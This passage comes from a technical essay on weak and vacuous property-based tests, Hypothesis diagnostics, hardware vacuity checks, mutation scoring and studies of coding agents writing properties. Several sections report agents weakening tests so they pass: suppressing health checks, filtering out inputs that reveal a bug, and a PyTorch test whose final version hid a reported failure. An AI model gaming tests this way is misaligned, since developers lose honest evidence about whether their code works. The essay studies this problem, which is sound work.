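        ys = dedupe(xs)
        assert len(ys) == len(set(ys))
        assert set(ys) == set(xs)
    except Exception:
        pass
```

In Python, a failed assertion raises an `AssertionError`, which is a kind of `Exception`, so the handler catches it too. This test is weaker than the one with no assertions, because even a dedupe that crashes on every list passes. The ghostwriter's handler avoids this by catching only the exception that the user allowed.

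### What the testing tools report

Hypothesis detects some of these problems by itself. Hypothesis' *Details and advanced features* shows a test containing `assume(False)`. Running it produces an `Unsatisfiable` error, with a message that 0 examples satisfied the assumptions. Trail of Bits warns that a test with a self-contradictory `assume()` passes after running no cases, which isn't true of Hypothesis but might be true of another library it covers.

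If a filter lets only a few inputs through, Hypothesis can raise a health check, a warning about conditions that make a test slow or less thorough. The bug report *New hypothesis fails on too much filtered output* reproduces the message from a test that failed this way after Hypothesis had filtered out 50 inputs and kept 7. In *Add option to set suppress_health_check in pytest*, the developers switched off this check by default and left a note to find out later why the tests filtered so much.

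Hypothesis encourages users to suppress a health check once they have judged that it won't cause a problem. An agent told to make the tests pass can add the same setting without making that judgement. Suppressing health checks doesn't make a test pass if it has no usable inputs at all. *HealthCheck/Unsatisfiable errors with newer version* (Hopper, 2022) describes a test that still ended in an `Unsatisfiable` error after Hopper had suppressed the health checks.

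Neither safeguard catches `test_branch` or `test_swallowed`, because Hypothesis doesn't track whether an assertion ran. The statistics it prints on request don't show this either. The Hypothesis documentation illustrates them with a test whose whole body is `pass`, and they list 100 passing examples and no invalid ones.

The tester can get more information by labelling the inputs. In Hypothesis, this line inside a test records whether each list has a repeat:

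```python
    event("repeat" if len(set(xs)) < len(xs) else "no repeat")
```

The statistics then show what percentage of the runs had each label. In `test_assumed`, if the line comes after the `assume()`, every list would have the label "no repeat". The tester can also put `@example([0, 0])` above the test so that Hypothesis always tries that list before generating others. This fixes a generator that produces too few repeats, but `test_assumed` would discard `[0, 0]` too.

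QuickCheck has similar functions. Its `label` and `classify` functions group the inputs and print the percentage in each group, for example that 7% of the lists had seven elements. Its `cover` function takes a minimum percentage for a group and prints a warning if the inputs fall short. Adding `checkCoverage` makes the test fail instead. A tester who required repeats in 30% of the lists would then find out about a poor generator without reading the statistics.

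These features help only if the tester thinks to use them, and other libraries provide fewer. In *Tyche*, Goldstein, Tao and colleagues (2024) compared the most popular property-testing frameworks in six languages. Four reported how many inputs they had discarded, though two of these did so only if the user set an option. One warned about a very high proportion of discards. The researchers give the example of a tree generator that mistakenly produces only the empty tree, so the test checks the same input repeatedly.

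Their own tool, Tyche, is a code editor extension that charts the number of distinct inputs, the proportion the test discarded and the sizes of the rest. In an online study with 40 participants, people using Tyche were more accurate than people using standard tools at judging which sets of test inputs would be good at finding bugs. Tyche can show that every list reaching dedupe had no repeats, but someone still has to recognise this as a problem.

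Some checks can run without anyone looking at a chart. Since February 2024, Hypothesis has recorded how often each `assume()` condition held, so that other tools can warn about one that never did. Hypothesis also lets a tester mark an explicit example as an expected failure. For dedupe, a tester could write `@example([[1]]).xfail(raises=TypeError)`, because Python raises a `TypeError` when code tries to put a list into a set. The handler in `test_swallowed` would catch that error, so the example would pass, and Hypothesis would report the unexpected pass as a failure.

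### Vacuity in hardware verification

Hardware engineers met the same problem in model checking, which proves that a model of a system satisfies a specification on every possible input. A typical specification is "every request is eventually followed by a grant". It has the form "if P then Q", so it also holds in a system that never receives a request. The proof is correct, but it provides no evidence that the system ever grants anything.

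Beer and colleagues gave the first formal treatment of such vacuous passes in 1997. By their definition, a formula passes vacuously if some part of it could be replaced with anything and the system would still satisfy it. For example, a system that never makes requests satisfies a formula requiring a grant for every request, and would still satisfy it if "grant" were replaced with anything else.

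Ball and Kupferman, in *Vacuity in Testing*, quote one laboratory's experience that "typically 20% of specifications pass vacuously" in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. Beer and colleagues added that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment. But Ben-David, Copty and colleagues write in *Vacuity in practice* that later studies reported vacuous passes that the engineers didn't consider a problem. The 20% figure is a rule of thumb from that laboratory's hardware projects, so it can't be used as an estimate for software tests.

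Beer and colleagues' algorithm worked only for a restricted set of formulas. Kupferman and Vardi extended the idea to a wider range of specifications, with a check for each occurrence of a part of the formula. The check replaces that occurrence with the constant that makes the formula hardest to satisfy, then runs the model checker again. The constant is "false" if the occurrence is under an even number of negations and "true" if the number is odd.

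Purandare and Somenzi, in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, describe vacuity detection as a search for properties that one could strengthen without making them fail. For example, in the specification "at every moment, either there is no request or an acknowledgement follows", replacing the acknowledgement with "false" leaves "there is never a request". Replacing the request, which is negated, with "true" leaves "an acknowledgement always follows", whether or not there was a request. A system that satisfies either of these stricter formulas satisfies the original vacuously.

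For a Python test, the equivalent is to replace the assertions with `assert False` and run the test again. If it still passes, the assertions had no effect. This exposes `test_swallowed` whatever `dedupe` does. It exposes `test_branch` when `dedupe` returns its input unchanged, but with the correct `dedupe`, the branch runs and the altered test fails. It doesn't expose `test_assumed`, because the assertions there run on every list that gets through the filter.

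Ball and Kupferman adapted the idea to software by treating the specification as a program that takes the input and output and returns true or false. A set of tests passes vacuously if some branch of that program never affects the result. They find such branches by measuring which branches run in the specification as well as in the code.

One of their examples is a procedure that should replace every "01" in a string with "21". It has a bug: it copies "00" without checking whether a 1 comes next. The string 0110100 exercises every case in the procedure and produces the correct output, so ordinary code coverage looks complete. But it never reaches the specification's branch for a 0 followed by "01". The simplest input for that branch is 001, which the procedure leaves unchanged when the answer should be 021.

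Ball and Kupferman also distinguish strong vacuity, where no input could make the unused part matter, from weak vacuity, where other inputs might. If dedupe returns its input unchanged, the assertion in `test_branch` can't run on any list, so the tester should look for a fault in the code or the test. If dedupe is correct but the generator uses `unique=True`, the assertion doesn't run either, and the tester needs a better generator.

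Vacuity checks can't find near-empty properties, though. The assertions in `test_shape` run on every list, so replacing them with `assert False` makes the test fail at once. The test isn't vacuous, but a dedupe that always returns `[]` still passes it.

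## What coding agents write when asked for properties

Naziri and colleagues provide the best evidence on how often agents write the empty or borrowed tests described so far. They had two tools write property-based tests for ten programs and classified 500 tests from one of the tools. They estimate that only 1.5% of that tool's tests check nothing more than that the program doesn't crash. Their classification gives much less information about how demanding the other tests are, or whether the expected answers came from the code being tested.

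### Two tools for writing properties

*Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?* (2023) presents Proptest-AI, which sends a language model two prompts. In the first, the model gets the documentation of one function and is asked to describe up to five properties of its output in plain English. In the second, it is asked to write Hypothesis tests of those properties. The tool doesn't run the tests. In its original evaluation, on 40 functions from ten Python libraries, 41.74% of the tests from the best configuration ran without error and passed.

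Agentic-PBT comes from Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*. It is a long prompt for a coding agent, which works through six steps:

1. The agent works out whether its target is a function, a file or a module.
2. It reads the documentation and the source code.
3. It proposes properties that the code explicitly claims to have, in its docstrings, its comments or the way other code uses it. It also reads the callers to learn which inputs the function expects.
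4. It writes Hypothesis tests for the most promising properties.
5. It runs the tests. If one fails, the agent checks whether the failure is reproducible, whether the input is realistic, whether the code really claims the property, and whether users would be affected. If it decides that the failure is a false alarm, it revises the test. If a test passes, the agent checks that the test is meaningful.
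6. It reports each remaining failure with the test, the shrunk input, a short script that reproduces the bug and, where possible, a patch.

Proptest-AI doesn't see the implementation, so it can't copy it directly, although the model may have memorized the code of a popular library. Agentic-PBT reads the implementation before proposing anything, so it could copy the code's logic into its properties.

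Naziri and colleagues ran Proptest-AI and Agentic-PBT on 30 documented features of each of ten programs: two deep learning libraries, two databases, two pieces of system software, two compilers and two serving engines, which run language models for many users at once. With Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5, Proptest-AI wrote 6,853 tests that could run and Agentic-PBT wrote 2,352. Each tool cost about $650 to run.

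The researchers then checked 30 distinct failures from each tool by hand. They judged that 30% of Agentic-PBT's failures and 13% of Proptest-AI's revealed a real fault. The samples were too small to establish a difference, with confidence intervals of 17% to 48% and 5% to 30%. Agentic-PBT's tests reached more of the code than Proptest-AI's in seven of the ten programs. The researchers classified only Agentic-PBT's tests, so there is no matching breakdown for Proptest-AI, which works from documentation alone.

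### What the tests check

Naziri and colleagues sampled 50 tests per program and labelled the main check in each, ignoring incidental checks such as those on the output's type. They weighted the results to represent all 2,622 tests that Agentic-PBT wrote for the ten programs.

| Main check | Share of tests |
|---|---|
| A condition on one output | 47.5% |
| A relation between two runs | 21.3% |
| Agreement with another implementation | 19.3% |
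| The program rejects an invalid input | 6.1% |
| A round trip | 3.5% |
| The program doesn't crash | 1.5% |
| A value given in the documentation | 0.8% |

The study groups conditions on one output, rejected inputs and documented values as "contracts", which together make up 54%. The mix depends on the program. Tests of deep learning libraries often compare results with those of a reference library such as NumPy. Tests of system software often check equivalences stated in the manual, for example that a crontab line starting with `@weekly` runs on the same schedule as one starting with `0 0 * * 0`. Some tests of serving engines, where a prompt has no single correct response, check that a response stays the same whatever other requests the engine is handling.

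The labels classify tests by the kind of check, not by its strength. A test that checks only that dedupe's output is no longer than its input would be labeled a contract, and so would a test with all three assertions from dedupe's docstring. The 1.5% therefore covers only the emptiest tests, and nobody knows how many of the contracts are nearly as weak.

These figures also don't separate out copied logic, because a test with a pasted loop counts as a contract, just as the cronie test does. Some of the 19.3% may not be independent either, because "another implementation" can be a different function or mode of the same program.

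### Where the properties come from

The researchers also recorded where each property was stated most directly. For 78% of the properties, this was in documentation, about half of them in docstrings or text that the program prints and the rest in separate files such as manuals. For 14%, it was in the code. Another 5% had no labeled source, and the few others came from elsewhere, such as the project's existing tests or a published standard.

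The serving engines were an exception, with 38% of properties coming from code and 56% from documentation. In the other four domains, between 8% and 14% of properties came from code. This difference of at least 24 percentage points is statistically significant, since Naziri and colleagues treat any gap of more than 17 points between domains as significant.

The 14% figure is not the share of mirroring properties, because "code" includes related code such as callers, which can provide independent evidence. For example, a caller that always takes the first element of a result relies on the result never being empty, and testing for that could expose a bug in the function.

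The 78% also doesn't measure whether tests are independent of the code. Suppose an agent copies the loop from `dedupe` into a test and names the test `test_keeps_first_occurrences`. The test would presumably get the label "documentation" because the docstring states that property, even though every expected value comes from the code.

The labels are also uncertain. One language model, Claude Opus 5.5, labelled all 500 tests, and a second, Gemini 3.1 Pro, independently labelled 100 of them. One of the researchers settled each disagreement. The models agreed on the type of check in 82% of cases and on the source in 75%. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.72 for the type of check but only 0.49 for the source. In 15 of the 25 disagreements about the source, Gemini had found no source.

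A script found the quoted passage in the agent's session record for 473 of the 478 tests with a named source. This shows that the passage was available to the agent, but the agent may have taken the expected values from somewhere else.

### What bug reports say about strength

In a separate bug hunt covering 742 features of the same programs, Agentic-PBT's tests led the researchers to report 180 bugs. Of these, 24 were crashes, uncaught exceptions or hangs, and the other 156 were wrong results, which a test without assertions would have missed. By the time of the study, maintainers had confirmed 109 of the reports and rejected 3. Other people had independently reported 44 of the confirmed bugs, which left 65 new ones.

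A comparison with fuzzers, tools that generate large numbers of inputs and mostly look for crashes, also suggests that the properties helped find bugs that fuzzers can miss. Over 12 hours, the fuzzer MetaMut found 23 crashes in the two compilers, while Agentic-PBT's tests found four, none of which MetaMut found. But MetaMut doesn't check whether a compiled program gives the right answer, so it can't find most of the kinds of bug that Agentic-PBT reported.

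However, a tool can find many bugs without writing strong properties. Maaz and colleagues ran the original version of Agentic-PBT with Claude Opus 4.1 on 933 modules from 100 Python packages, and it produced 984 bug reports. They had the model score the reports, drew 50 at random from the top 80%, and reviewed them by hand. They judged 28 to be real bugs, 16 of them worth reporting to the maintainers. These judgements were difficult, and the two reviewers' kappa was only 0.31 before they discussed their disagreements. Of the 21 reports that got full marks on a later scoring scheme, 18 were real bugs.

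The researchers sent five bugs to maintainers and published the agent's reports on them. Three of these bugs came from properties that badly wrong code could satisfy:

- A test of NumPy's sampler for the Wald distribution required every sample to be non-negative. A sampler that always returned 0 would pass, but the real one sometimes returned negative numbers.
- A test of a function that splits a dictionary into chunks required the chunks to add up to the original. A function that ignored the chunk size and returned everything in one chunk would pass, but the real one returned the first chunk repeatedly.
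- A test of a function that assigns colours to labels checked only that each colour was in a valid format. Giving every label the same colour would pass, but the real function left out a closing bracket.

Maintainers merged fixes for all three. A weak property can expose a bug if the code happens to violate it, so the number of bugs a tool finds isn't a good measure of how strong its properties are.

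The other two reports contain faulty tests. One property required different lists to have different hashes, which would expose a bug that gave every list the same hash. But the agent's own patch sorts the hashes of the elements, so [0, 1] and [1, 0] would still have the same hash. If Hypothesis generated that pair, the test would fail on the repaired code.

The last report concerns a function that calculates the date of Easter. The printed test asserts that Easter falls on a Sunday, but the assertion is inside a `try` block followed by `except Exception: pass`, so the test can't fail, for the same reason as `test_swallowed`. The report still gives 2480 as a failing year, and the agent's separate script does show Easter falling on a Friday that year. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function can return dates in a different calendar.

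### Incentives to weaken a test

Two of Agentic-PBT's instructions could lead to weaker tests. One tells the agent to "prefer writing sound but incomplete properties", and adds that 90% completeness is good enough. In this prompt, a sound test uses only inputs that the code should accept, and a complete test covers all such inputs. The instruction therefore lets the agent leave valid inputs out of the generator when it can't easily separate them from invalid ones, but it doesn't call for weaker assertions.

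This is a reasonable way to avoid false alarms, but the missing 10% is unlikely to be a random sample. An agent will tend to leave out inputs whose status is unclear, such as empty collections and extreme values, and the programmer may have been unsure about those too. The prompt partly guards against this by telling the agent not to restrict generators unnecessarily.

The other instruction is to revise a test whenever it raises a false alarm. The prompt suggests narrowing the range of values, filtering the generator, or using `assume()`, all of which remove inputs. If the agent mistakes a real bug for a false alarm, the revised test will exclude the inputs that trigger the bug and pass, just as `test_assumed` passes by excluding lists with repeats.

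Naziri and colleagues give an example from PyTorch in which the agent did recognise the bug. While testing `ifftshift`, which rearranges an array, the agent reported a failure when there were no dimensions to rearrange, but its final test no longer generated such calls. Anyone who received only the test file would see a passing test and no sign of the problem. The researchers recommend that such tools record the inputs they exclude.

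The prompt also has the agent scrutinise failures more than passes. For a passing test, the agent should check that the inputs are diverse and that the test verifies the claimed property and calls the real implementation. These checks might catch a test with no useful assertion, but they wouldn't catch a property that is valid but weak, such as dedupe never making a list longer, because the test does verify that claim.

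The prompt does, though, give the agent a strong incentive to write demanding properties. It states that the goal is to find genuine bugs and that one real bug is worth more than 100 passing tests, and properties that accept almost anything are unlikely to find bugs. An agent that has to make tests pass for code it has just written has the opposite incentive, because every failure means more work. The properties from Agentic-PBT may therefore be better than those agents usually write.

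### How many planted bugs the properties catch

When an agent tests real software, nobody knows how many bugs it missed. To make the misses countable, Jing and colleagues planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries for PBT-Bench (May 2026), a benchmark of 100 problems. Each bug breaks a documented rule, but the library's existing tests miss it, and the faulty code is at least two calls below the function that users call. To keep the benchmark hard, the researchers removed or redesigned problems on which two reference models both found every bug.

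The researchers gave eight models the problems with two different prompts. In the open-ended prompt, they asked for a test that fails because of a bug and suggested looking for properties that should always hold, but didn't mention Hypothesis or property-based testing. In the property-testing prompt, they asked for at least five Hypothesis tests derived from the documentation, told the agent not to read the source code while deriving them, and listed useful kinds of property, such as round trips and comparisons with a simple reference. With the property-testing prompt, the models found between 42.1% (Grok 4.1 Fast) and 83.4% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) of the bugs. Claude Opus 4.8, which they added later, found 81.2%.

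They also tried a shorter version of the prompt on four models to see which parts mattered. It kept the instructions to use Hypothesis and cover the whole documented specification, but left out the list of property types, the target of five tests and the step-by-step template. The table shows the average percentage of bugs found on the problems that each model attempted with all three prompts.

| Model | Open-ended | Shorter property prompt | Full property prompt |
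|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.3 | 80.8 | 81.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 53.5 | 71.3 | 78.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.0 | 79.3 | 84.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.1 | 49.6 | 60.9 |

Opus 4.8 did badly with the open-ended prompt because it usually stopped after finding one bug. It found at least one bug in 97% of the problems but every bug in only 12%. The shorter prompt more than doubled its score. The list of property types added almost nothing for Opus, but it seemed to help Qwen and DeepSeek. DeepSeek's figures are harder to interpret because it produced no test file in 22% of its runs with the shorter prompt.

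The researchers then examined 160 bugs that the original eight models had missed with the full property prompt. A rule-based program assigned each miss to one category. The two largest categories, at 31% each, were misuse of `assume()` and generators with the wrong range of values. One test contained `assume(val1 != val2)`, although the bug appeared only when they were equal. The prompt had no loop for revising false alarms and described immediate failures as "excellent", so agents evidently filter out inputs that would reveal bugs even without Agentic-PBT's instructions.

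In another 21% of the misses, the test's expected value was wrong. Only one of the 160 misses came from an under-specified property, such as a check that the result isn't `None`. This suggests that poor inputs caused far more misses than near-empty assertions did, at least when the prompt explained which properties to look for. But the program put each miss in a single category, so a test with both a bad generator and a weak assertion would count only once.

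The benchmark also gives a rough indication of self-reference. In 22 of the 160 misses (about 14%), the agent had used the library under test as its own oracle. In one, a model given the open-ended prompt wrote a test that read a calendar file back with the same faulty parser that had produced the value. However, these cases are mostly round trips, many of which don't mirror the code. The 14% is also a share of missed bugs, and the share among all the agents' properties could be much higher or lower.

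### Assertions in agents' ordinary tests

Other studies cover far more tests, but they are about agents' tests in general, most of which use fixed examples. They give some idea of agents' testing habits but can't show how often agents write weak properties.

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) classifies 8,796 assertions by form. Agents using five models wrote them in temporary test files while fixing 500 GitHub issues. Depending on the model, 52–60% of the assertions compared a result with an exact value, 15–20% were sanity checks, for example that a value exists or has the right type, and 17–23% checked what the paper calls a property, such as whether a dictionary contains a key. A property in this sense needn't hold for every input.

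The files also contained about five statements that printed a value for every assertion. An agent that reads a printed result is acting as the oracle itself, so it may have checked the output even if the test file has few assertions. But the file doesn't record that check, so someone who runs it later gets only the printed values.

In *All Smoke, No Alarm*, Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026) examined 86,156 changes to test files in pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) by five coding agents. They found that 80.2% of the changes added only weak checks or none. Their weak category includes checks that a value exists, bare true-or-false assertions, and checks that the code called a particular function.

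By contrast, Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026) found in *Testing with Coding Agents* that tests added with an agent's help contain an oracle more often than tests developers add without an agent. They compared 114,134 merged pull requests from 391 Java projects, controlling for differences between projects and for the size of each change. The odds that a test had an oracle were 1.71 times as high with an agent. For example, if 80% of tests added without an agent had an oracle, about 87% of those added with an agent would have one.

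These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measure different things. Chen and colleagues give shares of the assertions in a file, so tests without assertions don't affect their percentages. Banik and colleagues count changes to files and look only at the lines each change adds. If an agent renames a variable in a file full of good assertions, the change counts as having no oracle. In newly created files, where the added lines are the whole file, the share with strong checks ranged from 18% for OpenAI Codex to 67% for Claude Code. Codex also produced 65% of the pull requests in the data, so it heavily influences the overall figure.

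The 80.2% also has no human baseline. Developers make many small changes to test files too, and the same method might rate most of those as weak. Milanese and colleagues do compare agents with developers, but only on whether an oracle is present, not on how strong it is. They also include only merged pull requests, in which a developer may have improved the agent's tests. The agents in Banik and colleagues' data were active between December 2024 and July 2025, whereas the Java pull requests run to April 2026.

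All three studies judge assertions by their form, and they sometimes differ on which forms are good. Chen and colleagues class `assert isinstance(ys, list)` as a sanity check, while Banik and colleagues class it as a strong check. `assert dedupe(xs) == dedupe(xs)` would rate well in all three because it is an equality check and counts as an oracle.

### How developers' properties compare

De Oliveira and colleagues drew their 367 developer-written tests at random from 7,612 property-based tests in 244 Python projects, and two of the researchers independently assigned each test to one of nine categories. The most common category, comparison with a trusted implementation, made up 29.97% of the tests. For Agentic-PBT the figure is 19.3%, but the programs were very different. For the deep learning libraries alone it is 27%, with a margin of error of up to 12 percentage points, so it is not clearly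 different from the developers' figure.

Developers also write near-empty properties. De Oliveira and colleagues added a category for tests that only check whether the program crashes on random inputs, a category their smaller, earlier study had not identified. But most of the developers' properties required more than filling in a template. The researchers found that the Hypothesis ghostwriter could fully generate only 18% of 203 tests of kinds it supports in principle.

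These studies don't include a count of copied-logic properties, whether written by agents or developers. Counting them would require finding out where the expected values in each test came from. Naziri and colleagues searched session records for the source of each property. Those records would be a good place to start, since they show what the agent had read before it wrote the test.

There is also little evidence about agents that write property-based tests for their own code. In PBT-Bench and both studies of Agentic-PBT, the agents tested existing software, usually with documentation written by other people. An agent testing a function it has just written may have only a short user request to work from, and it already has an implementation it could copy.

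## Scoring a property by mutating the code

Mutation analysis, also called mutation testing, measures a property's strength by breaking the code on purpose and checking whether the test fails. This is more direct than classifying assertions by form, which can't measure their strength. Tautological and near-empty properties get low scores if the tester handles crashes properly. But a property that checks the code against a pasted copy of itself gets a perfect score, because its expected values are exactly what the unbroken code returns.

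### Six broken versions of dedupe

The tester starts by running the test on the original code. It must pass there, because a test that always fails would seem to detect every fault. She then makes mutants, which are copies of the code with one small change each. Tools such as mutmut do this for Python by applying fixed rules, for example altering a condition or replacing a return value with `None`. Finally, she runs the test on every mutant. If the test fails on a mutant, it kills that mutant, and otherwise the mutant survives. Bartocci, Mariani and colleagues (2023), in *Property-Based Mutation Testing*, give the usual formula for the score:

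mutation score = killed mutants ÷ (valid mutants − equivalent mutants)

A valid mutant is one that compiles. An equivalent mutant behaves exactly like the original on every input, so no test can kill it.

The loop version of dedupe has many possible mutants. These six are enough to show how the scores work:

| Name | Change | Result for [3, 1, 3, 2] |
|---|---|---|
| none | `return None` instead of `return out` | None |
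| empty | `if x in seen` instead of `if x not in seen` | [] |
| unchanged | no `seen.add(x)` | [3, 1, 3, 2] |
| reversed | `out.insert(0, x)` instead of `out.append(x)` | [2, 1, 3] |
| shortened | `return out[1:]` instead of `return out` | [1, 2] |
| crashing | `seen = None` instead of `seen = set()` | TypeError |

The next table shows how eight tests score on them. All eight draw ordinary lists of integers, some with repeats. The full specification is `dedupe(xs) == sorted(set(xs), key=xs.index)`, which puts the distinct elements in order of first occurrence.

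| Test | Kills | Score | Score without the crashing mutant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only calls dedupe | crashing | 1/6 | 0/5 |
| `dedupe(xs) == dedupe(xs)` | crashing | 1/6 | 0/5 |
| Result is a list | none, crashing | 2/6 | 1/5 |
| No duplicates | none, unchanged, crashing | 3/6 | 2/5 |
| Same elements as the input | none, empty, shortened, crashing | 4/6 | 3/5 |
| No duplicates and same elements | all but reversed | 5/6 | 4/5 |
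| Full specification | all | 6/6 | 5/5 |
| Pasted loop | all | 6/6 | 5/5 |

Apart from the pasted loop, the scores rank the tests sensibly. The one surviving mutant in the sixth row reveals the missing requirement about order.

Mutants can also expose some tests that take their expected answers from the code they check. The test that shares the helper `_kept` with `dedupe` kills mutants of `dedupe`'s own line, but not mutants that make `_kept` pick the wrong positions. Mutating only the body of `dedupe` would therefore give this test a high score, and the problem would show up only after mutating the helper too.

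### Kills that owe nothing to the assertion

The first two tests in the table score 1/6 even though neither constrains the output. The crashing mutant raises an exception on every non-empty list, so any test that calls dedupe and lets exceptions through will fail on it. With six mutants the effect is small, but if 40 of 100 mutants crashed, a test with no assertion would score 40%, and a reader might take it for a moderately good test.

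Zhang and Zhai (2026) guard against this in two ways in *POSTCONDBENCH*, a benchmark in which language models write postconditions (conditions that must hold when a method returns) for 420 Python and Java methods from open-source projects. They remove mutants that throw exceptions in normal use. When they run the remaining mutants, they count a kill only if a postcondition fails and record any other exception separately.

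For ordinary Python tests, removing the crashing mutants is the safer of these two measures. The "no duplicates" test evaluates `len(ys)`, which raises a `TypeError` before the comparison runs if dedupe returns `None`. A scorer that counted only failed assertions would not count this as a kill. It would if `assert isinstance(ys, list)` were added on the line above, even though the test would still accept exactly the same outputs.

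Another way to isolate what the assertions contribute is to delete them, score the bare call, and subtract its kills from each property's total. The bare call kills only the crashing mutant, so the assertions account for one kill in the type check, two in "no duplicates" and five in the full specification. This works even when nobody has sorted the mutants, and it takes one extra run per mutant.

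A similar problem arises in formal verification. *MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) mutates programs in Dafny, a language in which programmers write specifications alongside the code and a verifier tries to prove that the code meets them. A mutant that fails to verify counts as killed by the specification. But some mutations, such as inserting a `continue` before the line that advances a loop counter, can stop Dafny from proving that the loop ends. Verification then fails regardless of what the specification requires of the result.

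### Whether to fix the property or the generator

A mutant can survive because the property is weak or because the generator never drew an input that would expose it. Testing researchers identify four conditions for killing a mutant. The test must reach the changed line, the change must put the program into a wrong state, that state must affect the output, and the oracle must check the part of the output that is wrong.

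The mutant of dedupe that returns its input unchanged meets the first two conditions on any non-empty list, because the set of seen elements stays empty when it shouldn't. It meets the third only if the list contains a repeat. These three conditions depend on the lists the generator produces, but the fourth depends on the property's assertion. For example, the mutant doesn't meet the fourth condition if the property only checks for the "same elements as the input", because that assertion accepts the wrong output.

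Bartocci and colleagues turn this into a definition. They work on models of control systems for cars and aircraft, which engineers test against written safety requirements. One of these systems, an automatic transmission controller, is required to keep engine speed and vehicle speed below certain limits. Several of their tests ran a faulty transmission component and changed both speeds, but never pushed either over its limit. A rule that counts any difference in output as a kill would credit these tests, even though they wouldn't have revealed the fault to anyone checking the requirement.

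For a property φ, they therefore say that a set of tests φ-kills a mutant if, on at least one test, the original program satisfies φ and the mutant violates it. They call a mutant φ-trivially different if no valid input could have this effect. Equivalent mutants are a special case, since they never violate a property that the original satisfies.

Suppose a test of dedupe checks only that the output has no duplicates, and its generator uses `unique=True`. Leaving aside the crashing mutant, four mutants survive. The empty, reversed and shortened mutants never return a duplicate, so they are φ-trivially different. No generator would catch them, so the tester has to strengthen the property. The unchanged mutant violates the property when given [0, 0], because it returns [0, 0], but the generator never produces that input, so the generator is at fault.

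The two causes combine neatly. Let N be the number of non-equivalent mutants, E the number that some valid input could expose through the property, and K the number that the test kills. Then

K/N = (K/E) × (E/N).

The first factor depends on how well the inputs exercise the property, and it is the score that Bartocci and colleagues propose. The second is the share of mutants that the property could catch with perfect inputs, so it estimates the property's strength. For the five mutants that don't crash:

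| Property | Generator | K/E | E/N | K/N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No duplicates | lists with repeats | 2/2 | 2/5 | 2/5 |
| No duplicates | `unique=True` | 1/2 | 2/5 | 1/5 |
| No duplicates and same elements | lists with repeats | 4/4 | 4/5 | 4/5 |
| Full specification | `unique=True` | 4/5 | 5/5 | 4/5 |

The last two tests have the same mutation score, but one needs a better property and the other needs a better generator. The tester can't tell from the overall score which fix a test needs.

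The first row also shows why K/E is the wrong number for comparing properties. "No duplicates" has a K/E of 1 because the calculation excludes every mutant that the property can't catch. For `dedupe(xs) == dedupe(xs)`, it would exclude all the mutants and the score would be 0/0. This is a serious problem when an agent wrote the property, but not when engineers have a fixed safety requirement and want to know whether their tests exercise it.

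Calculating E is the hard part, because no algorithm can decide in general whether a mutant is φ-trivially different. Bartocci and colleagues search for inputs that violate the property, but a failed search doesn't prove that none exist. For a function as simple as dedupe, it would be enough to try all 121 lists of up to four elements drawn from 0, 1 and 2. Whenever one of these properties can catch one of the five mutants, at least one of those lists exposes the violation.

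Dafny avoids the generator problem because its verifier checks the code for all valid inputs. Amaral and colleagues describe a method that should return every element that two arrays have in common. Its specification requires only that everything in the result belongs to both arrays. If someone deletes the `if` block that adds elements to the result, the method always returns an empty list and still verifies. The specification should also require that everything in both arrays belongs to the result, and the loop needs a matching condition so that the verifier can complete the proof.

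Another tool for Dafny, IronSpec, mutates the specification rather than the code. It makes a requirement stricter and checks whether the code still verifies. If it does, the original requirement was weaker than it could have been. Amaral and colleagues report that IronSpec found two faulty specifications this way in 14 methods.

### Survivors that aren't mistakes

Some surviving mutants call for no repair. If someone changes `if x not in seen` to `if x not in out`, dedupe still gives the same result for every list of integers, because `seen` and `out` always contain the same elements. The function gets slower on long lists, but no check of its output could detect the change. Counting this mutant would lower the full specification's score to 6/7. The tester should leave it out, but first she has to determine that it is equivalent to the original, which no algorithm can do for every program.

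For MutDafny, Amaral and colleagues collected 147 mutation rules from popular tools for six other languages. They could apply 97 of these to Dafny, but seven of those would have produced only equivalent mutants. After merging duplicates and adding new rules based on past bug fixes, they had 40 rules. They ran the tool on 794 programs and examined 284 of the surviving mutants by hand. This led them to five weak specifications, or about one for every 57 mutants examined. More than five of the 284 may have been useful, since one weak specification can let several mutants survive.

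Zhang and Zhai avoid most of this reading by keeping only mutants that fail the project's existing tests. If a test is reliable, its failure proves that the mutant isn't equivalent. But this filter also discards every fault that the existing tests miss, and a new property would be most useful for catching those faults. For PBT-Bench, Jing and colleagues instead planted only bugs that the library's own tests didn't catch.

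A surviving mutant may also be correct even though it behaves differently from the original. Suppose dedupe's docstring specified each distinct element once, in any order. The reversed mutant would then be correct, so the best possible property would accept it and score 5/6. The pasted loop would reject it and score 6/6, but only because it requires an order that the docstring doesn't.

Real functions can often return results in a different order, word error messages differently or choose another equally good answer and still be correct. A tester who sees a mutant survive after such a change should check the documentation before strengthening the property, but an agent told to kill every mutant has a reason to skip that check.

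### Mutants made by hand

One way to avoid pointless mutants is to write them by hand, as Hughes did for his binary search tree. *A Declarative Framework for Hand-Crafted Mutation Analysis and Management* (Keles, 2026) includes a serious bug that a well-ordering property can miss. When the mutant inserts a key into a nonempty tree, it discards the tree and returns a new one that holds only that key. A tree with one node is always well ordered, so the property passes. A property that only looks up the inserted key passes too. To kill this mutant, a property has to check the other keys, as Hughes's model-based property does by comparing the whole tree with a sorted list.

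In *Etna*, Keles, Shi and colleagues (2026) reused Hughes's bugs and properties for a platform that compares ways of generating test inputs. Their basic unit is a task, which pairs a mutant with a property that it violates. They chose hand-made mutants so that each would break some part of the specification. *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?* raises a similar objection to automatic mutants, that a change to the source code needn't violate any property of the function, so it mutates outputs instead.

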